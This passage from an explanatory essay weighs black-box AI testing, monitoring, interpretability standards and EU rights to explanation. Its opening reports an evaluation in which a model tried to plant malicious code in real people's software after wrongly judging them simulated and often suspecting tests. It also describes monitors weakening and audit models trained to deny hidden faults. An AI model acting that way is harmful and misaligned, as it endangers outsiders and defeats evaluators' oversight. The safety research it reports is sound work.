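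A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. During a UK AISI evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software belonging to people outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

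Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think the situation isn't real. Good behaviour is less informative. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly argues that passing an assessment proves little if a model with bad aims could also have passed. To tell whether a pass is genuine, testers need some evidence of what happens inside the model, so testing cannot fully replace understanding here.

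### Staged release and monitoring

Reliabilists can reply that testing should continue after a model is released. A developer could give it to a few users first, watch what happens, and then expand access. Cases from real use reduce the problem of unrepresentative tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* accepts that tests before release are still necessary, but argues that control should depend mainly on staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

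Suppose the first users give a model 30,000 independent tasks and nobody finds a serious failure. The 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of serious failures is then 1 in 10,000 for tasks like theirs. But early users may be more skilled or careful than later ones, and the bound covers only failures that someone notices.

Monitoring also reveals some faults only after they have hurt people. The painkiller Vioxx passed its trials and was on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004, when a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. People have time to act when a harm is slow and reversible, but they may have no time to stop an AI agent from deleting a hospital's records.

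Developers often use another AI model to monitor an agent. The monitor reads the agent's actions and written reasoning and can block a harmful step. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Monitoring is still worth doing, but it is a poor reason to care less about understanding the model, because a monitor works best when the agent's reasoning is readable and honest.

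### Human experts are opaque too

London, like Babic and colleagues, also points out that people trust human experts whose minds they cannot inspect. A doctor's judgement depends on associations that the doctor may be unable to describe, and a judge may not know what caused a decision. Patients rely instead on doctors' training, qualifications and results. Demanding a complete explanation from a model but not from a doctor looks like a double standard.

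The comparison is partly fair, but people have long experience of how other people fail. They know that a tired doctor makes more mistakes and that a judge may favour a friend. They have much less experience of how a new model fails, and its faults may be nothing like a person's. A poor doctor also harms only their own patients, while thousands of hospitals could install the same faulty model. Human experts can also behave better when watched, which is why inspectors sometimes arrive unannounced, but it is much harder to surprise a model that suspects a test 96% of the time.

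If a hospital lets an experienced radiologist work without explaining every judgement, it could reasonably use a black box that reads scans more accurately, as long as it has tested the model on similar patients and keeps checking the results. This argument is much weaker for an agent that can act on the open internet, meets unfamiliar situations every day, and may have been updated since it was last tested.

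## What would count as solving the black-box problem?

Researchers, courts and campaigners use at least five standards for deciding whether people understand a model well enough, and a model can meet one while failing the others. A hospital may be content with a model that passes every test, while a patient whom the model misjudges wants to know why. Both may be reasonable, because they need to know different things about the model.

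### Zednik's four questions

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, in which a system is opaque to anyone who does not know everything relevant to explaining what it does. On this definition, a model is opaque only relative to a person, and what that person needs to know depends on their role. Zednik therefore suggests speaking of many black-box problems instead of one.

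To sort out what people need to know, Zednik borrows four questions from David Marr, who studied how brains process what the eyes see:

- **What** does the model do? The answer says which output it gives for each input.
- **Why** does it do that? The answer says which facts about the world the output depends on.
- **How** does it do it? The answer gives the steps between input and output.
- **Where** does it do it? The answer says which physical parts carry out the steps.

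"Why" has an unusual meaning here. Zednik illustrates it with a well-known, probably invented story about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs. All the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the enemy ones under cloud, so the network learned to recognise the weather instead. Anyone could see what it did, which was to sort the photographs correctly. The answer to "why" was the clouds, which a person could discover by comparing the photographs, without studying the network's weights.

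"How" questions usually do require looking inside the model. Hupkes and colleagues (2018), whose work Zednik discusses, wanted to know how a network calculates sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). It might work out the innermost bracket first, or it might keep a running total from left to right, flipping signs as needed. Both methods end at −1, but just after the network reads the 3, the first has reached −1 and the second has reached 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. The researchers trained a second network to read such intermediate values from the first network's activity, and the results fitted the running-total method better.

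### One loan refusal, seen by three people

Zednik's main example is a bank that uses a neural network to score loan applicants. Suppose the network gives an applicant a risk of 0.794 and the bank refuses the loan.

| Person | Main question | An answer that would let them do their job |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Why | Which facts about the applicant raised the risk, and whether those facts are correct |
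| Bank's engineer | How, and sometimes where | Which internal steps raised the score, and how to change them |
| Regulator | Why, and sometimes how | Whether the network treats a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk |

Zednik imagines that the network has learned a category resembling "foolhardy" and applies it to an applicant who once lost money in a Ponzi scheme. The engineer has to find this category inside the network to correct it, while the applicant only needs to know that the old loss counted against them. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) warns that a model can use information that nobody asked the applicant for, so even this may be hard to discover.

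Answering one of the three people's questions can depend on answering another, although the table lists them separately. Suppose the "foolhardy" category is strongest for people who send money abroad. The regulator can't tell whether the network penalises immigrants until the engineer has worked out what the category responds to.

Zednik also says little about how to check an explanation. In 2019 he thought existing methods could already answer many people's questions. One of his examples was a saliency map of a handwritten 2 in which the highlighted pixels look like a 2. But Rudin shows saliency maps of a husky that look almost the same for two unrelated labels, which is a good reason to be less confident. Zednik's framework helps to decide whom an explanation is for, but people still need a standard for judging whether it is good enough.

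### Following the whole calculation

The strictest standard is that a person can follow the model's calculation from beginning to end. Rudin wants this for high-stakes decisions wherever possible. Researchers could measure it by giving people the model and 20 new applications, asking them to work out the scores, and recording how many they get right and how long they take. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly asked people to guess the prices a model would predict for flats.

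A patient person with a calculator could work through the UK's liver score, but the score still left out everything after the fifth year. People can follow a calculation without learning whether the developers chose the right thing to predict. Rudin replies that people can use an interpretable model to find and correct mistakes, which is much harder with a black box. This is a strong reply when the interpretable model is about as accurate as the black box, but it offers little help with a leading language model, because nobody could follow its calculation in a lifetime.

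### Predicting the effect of a change

People who study neural networks often settle for a weaker standard. They ask whether an explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the part of the model it describes. Madsen and colleagues include this test among their five conditions for an interpretable model.

Zednik describes an early example by Bau and colleagues (2018), who studied a network that generates pictures of churches. They found the units that were active where the network drew trees. When they switched these units off, the trees disappeared but the pictures still looked realistic. They removed unwanted patterns in the same way, by switching off the units that produced them. Hupkes and colleagues could read the running total from their network, but Zednik doubts that their method could be used to change what the network does.

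To measure this properly, researchers would write down their predictions before making any changes. They would also choose the inputs at random, because an explanation may work only on hand-picked examples. Anthropic's published attribution graphs, for instance, were all successful cases.

An explanation that predicts a model's behavior perfectly can still mislead. If a "sports" concept also contains information about gender, a researcher could predict exactly how changing the concept affects a job applicant's rating without knowing that gender caused part of the effect. Madsen and colleagues separately require a concept's name to be accurate, but this is harder to test because someone has to think of gender before they can look for it.

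### Finding planted faults

In auditing games, success means finding a planted fault, and researchers use the results mainly to compare methods of investigation. The results depend on both the share of planted faults that investigators find and how often they raise false alarms.

Suppose an auditor examines 100 models, ten of which have a serious fault. The auditor flags eight of the ten but also flags nine of the 90 sound models, so more than half of the 17 flagged models are sound. Of the 83 models that pass, two are faulty. If the auditor finds eight in ten planted faults but finds natural faults only half as often, six of the 87 models that pass will be faulty.

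Nobody knows how large that drop is, because measuring it would require a list of the natural faults that auditors have missed. *AuditBench* partly answers this objection by training its models to deny their hidden behaviour, which makes the faults harder to find. Supporters can also reply that a method which misses planted faults is unlikely to do better on natural ones. The games are therefore better at showing that a method doesn't work than at showing that a model is safe.

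### Predicting failures before they occur

A more demanding standard is that developers should understand a model well enough to predict where it will fail, as an engineer who understands a bridge can say what load would break it. OpenAI's researchers met this standard on a small scale when they examined the bracket circuit in their sparse model and predicted two kinds of mistake.

A company could test itself by publishing a list of expected failures before it releases a model. Suppose it lists 20 kinds of failure, and users later report 60 kinds, including 15 from the list. Three-quarters of the company's predictions were right, but it foresaw only a quarter of the kinds that occurred. The share of failures it foresaw matters more to anyone the model might harm.

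The company could also predict well without understanding anything, by listing the mistakes its previous model made. A fair test would include a second team that sees only past test results. If that team predicts as well as the one that looks inside the model, looking inside has added nothing. For safety, it doesn't matter where a correct warning comes from, but past mistakes are a poor guide to a failure that has never happened before, which is where understanding should help most.

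### Contesting a decision

Most people affected by a model will never examine it. They want to find out whether a decision was wrong and, if so, have it corrected. European judges have partly adopted this as a standard, in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract.

An Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. As SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a way that let her understand and challenge the decision. Neither the algorithm nor a list of every step would have been enough. So a company could publish its whole model and still fail to give the explanation the law requires.

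The court suggested telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, and a bank can produce one without opening the model. It changes one fact in the application, runs the model again, and sees whether the decision changes. In this invented example, the bank refuses anyone whose risk is 0.5 or more:

| Change to the application | Risk | Decision |
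|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | Refuse |
| Income €12,000 higher | 0.49 | Approve |
| Born in the country instead of abroad | 0.47 | Approve |

The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that a higher income would have got them the loan, without mentioning the last row. The explanation would be accurate, but the applicant wouldn't know that the model had discriminated against them.

SmarterArticles reports that three researchers in Germany have shown that people cannot use popular explanation methods to tell whether a decision about them was wrong. SHAP, for example, divides a score among the input variables in the same way whether the score is right or wrong.

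Researchers could test this standard directly with real refusals, some containing a known mistake, such as a debt that belongs to someone else. They would count how many applicants notice the mistake, how many get it corrected, and how long that takes. Even a bank that did well might be treating a whole group unfairly without applicants noticing, since each sees only their own case. The European consumer organisation BEUC wants explanations that let people challenge decisions effectively. It argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that obscure decisions also leave companies without enough scrutiny. An organisation that collected hundreds of explanations might notice a pattern that no single applicant could see, but only if the explanations included the relevant facts.

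### What EU law requires

European Union law now includes three separate rights to an explanation. The EU's AI Act also requires suppliers of certain AI systems to give information to the organisations that use them.

| Rule | Who must explain | To whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | The organisation responsible for the data | The person the decision affects | May 2018 |
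| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The lender | The borrower | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses the system | The person the decision affects | 2 August 2026, though possibly without effect until December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The company that supplies the system | The organisation that uses it | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |

The GDPR right covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It may still apply when a bank employee signs the refusal, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as the decision if the lender gives it a determining role. If a company says an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

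According to SmarterArticles, the credit directive has a lower threshold, requiring only that automated processing be involved. Borrowers can ask for an explanation, give their own view, and have a human review the decision. This comes closest to the standard of contesting a decision, because borrowers can use the explanation to seek a correction.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it. The Commission's original proposal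 gave affected people no individual rights, as AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) points out, and BEUC campaigned for this one.

It is uncertain when anyone can first rely on the right in Article 86, which concerns high-risk systems. The AI Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. But in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, which now apply to credit scoring only from 2 December 2027.

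The same law largely exempts systems that companies put into service before the new date, unless they later change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. On a plain reading, a bank that introduces a credit model in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, makes a similar point about hiring systems. The GDPR and the credit directive are therefore more useful than the AI Act to someone whose bank refuses them a loan today.

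### Whether a black box could comply

A model could probably satisfy Articles 13 and 86 while remaining a black box to the people who made it. The European Commission's *Article 13* page says that a high-risk system must be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. In Zednik's example, the bank's staff would need to know that 0.794 means a high risk, how accurate such scores are, and when they become unreliable. The supplier can learn all of this by testing the model.

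Article 13 also requires suppliers to describe known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system could endanger people's health, safety or rights. This is a weak form of predicting failures, since it covers only what the supplier could foresee. Suppliers must describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which suggests that some lawful systems will lack this ability.

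Under Article 86 the bank has to explain its decision, and could do so by saying how much weight it gave the score and which facts raised the score. Dziennik.pl's *Bank oceni klienta dzięki AI*, a Polish guide to the rules for bank customers, says a bank would not have to hand over the model's code. But saying that an application failed the bank's "internal criteria" might not be enough.

If the bank relies on LIME or SHAP to identify which facts raised the score, the explanation may not match what the model did. Neither article specifies how faithful an explanation has to be. Under the GDPR, the Court of Justice asked for the principles "actually applied", and a strict court could use those words to reject an explanation that only approximates the model. A bank with an interpretable model would face much less of this risk.

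### Whether full understanding is the right target

Some people think nobody should expect to understand a large model completely. Zednik points out that cognitive scientists no longer assume they can describe everything in the brain using everyday concepts. They use approximations, and mathematical methods that reduce thousands of variables to a few. AI researchers might do the same, in which case ordinary people would sometimes have to depend on an expert witness to protect their rights. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has similarly given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. Reliabilists go further, saying people can trust a well-tested model without any explanation.

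Other sciences give this view some support. An engineer can explain why a boiler burst from its temperature and pressure, without tracking individual molecules. Complete detail may not help, as Creel's example of tracing every neuron showed.

The opposing view is that a simplified explanation leaves something out, and the fault may be in the omitted part. Rudin makes this kind of objection to post-hoc explanation. The comparison with a boiler is also too favourable. Engineers can ignore individual molecules because their movements average out, whereas a language model's worst behaviour might depend on a few features that matter once in a million conversations.

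How well people need to understand a model depends on what they want to show. One good experiment can show that a credit model penalises people born abroad. Showing that it never does is much harder, because an engineer has to rule out every combination of variables that could stand in for birthplace.

But ruling out a fault does not always require understanding the whole model. To show that an EBM never raises an applicant's risk when their income rises, an engineer needs to check only the income curve and the pair terms that include income. Nobody can yet rule out the serious faults of a large language model with a similarly limited check. Partial understanding is therefore often enough for an applicant or a bank, but not for a regulator who has to certify that a language model has no hidden aim.

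### The five standards compared

| Standard | Who uses it | Test | What could pass and still be seriously wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person can follow the whole calculation | Rudin, for high-stakes decisions | People work out the model's output for new cases | A readable formula that predicts the wrong thing, like the five-year liver score |
| An explanation predicts the effect of changes | Madsen and colleagues, as one of five conditions | Researchers record predictions, then change the model on random inputs | A concept that contains more than its name says |
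| Investigators can find planted faults | Researchers who run auditing games | Share of faults found, and false alarms on sound models | A natural fault unlike any that researchers have planted |
| Developers can predict failures | OpenAI's researchers, for one small circuit | Share of later failures that the developer listed before release | A model whose worst failure is rare and new |
| People can contest a decision and have it corrected | BEUC and, in part, the Court of Justice | Share of known mistakes that applicants notice and get corrected | A model that treats a group unfairly in a way no single applicant can see |
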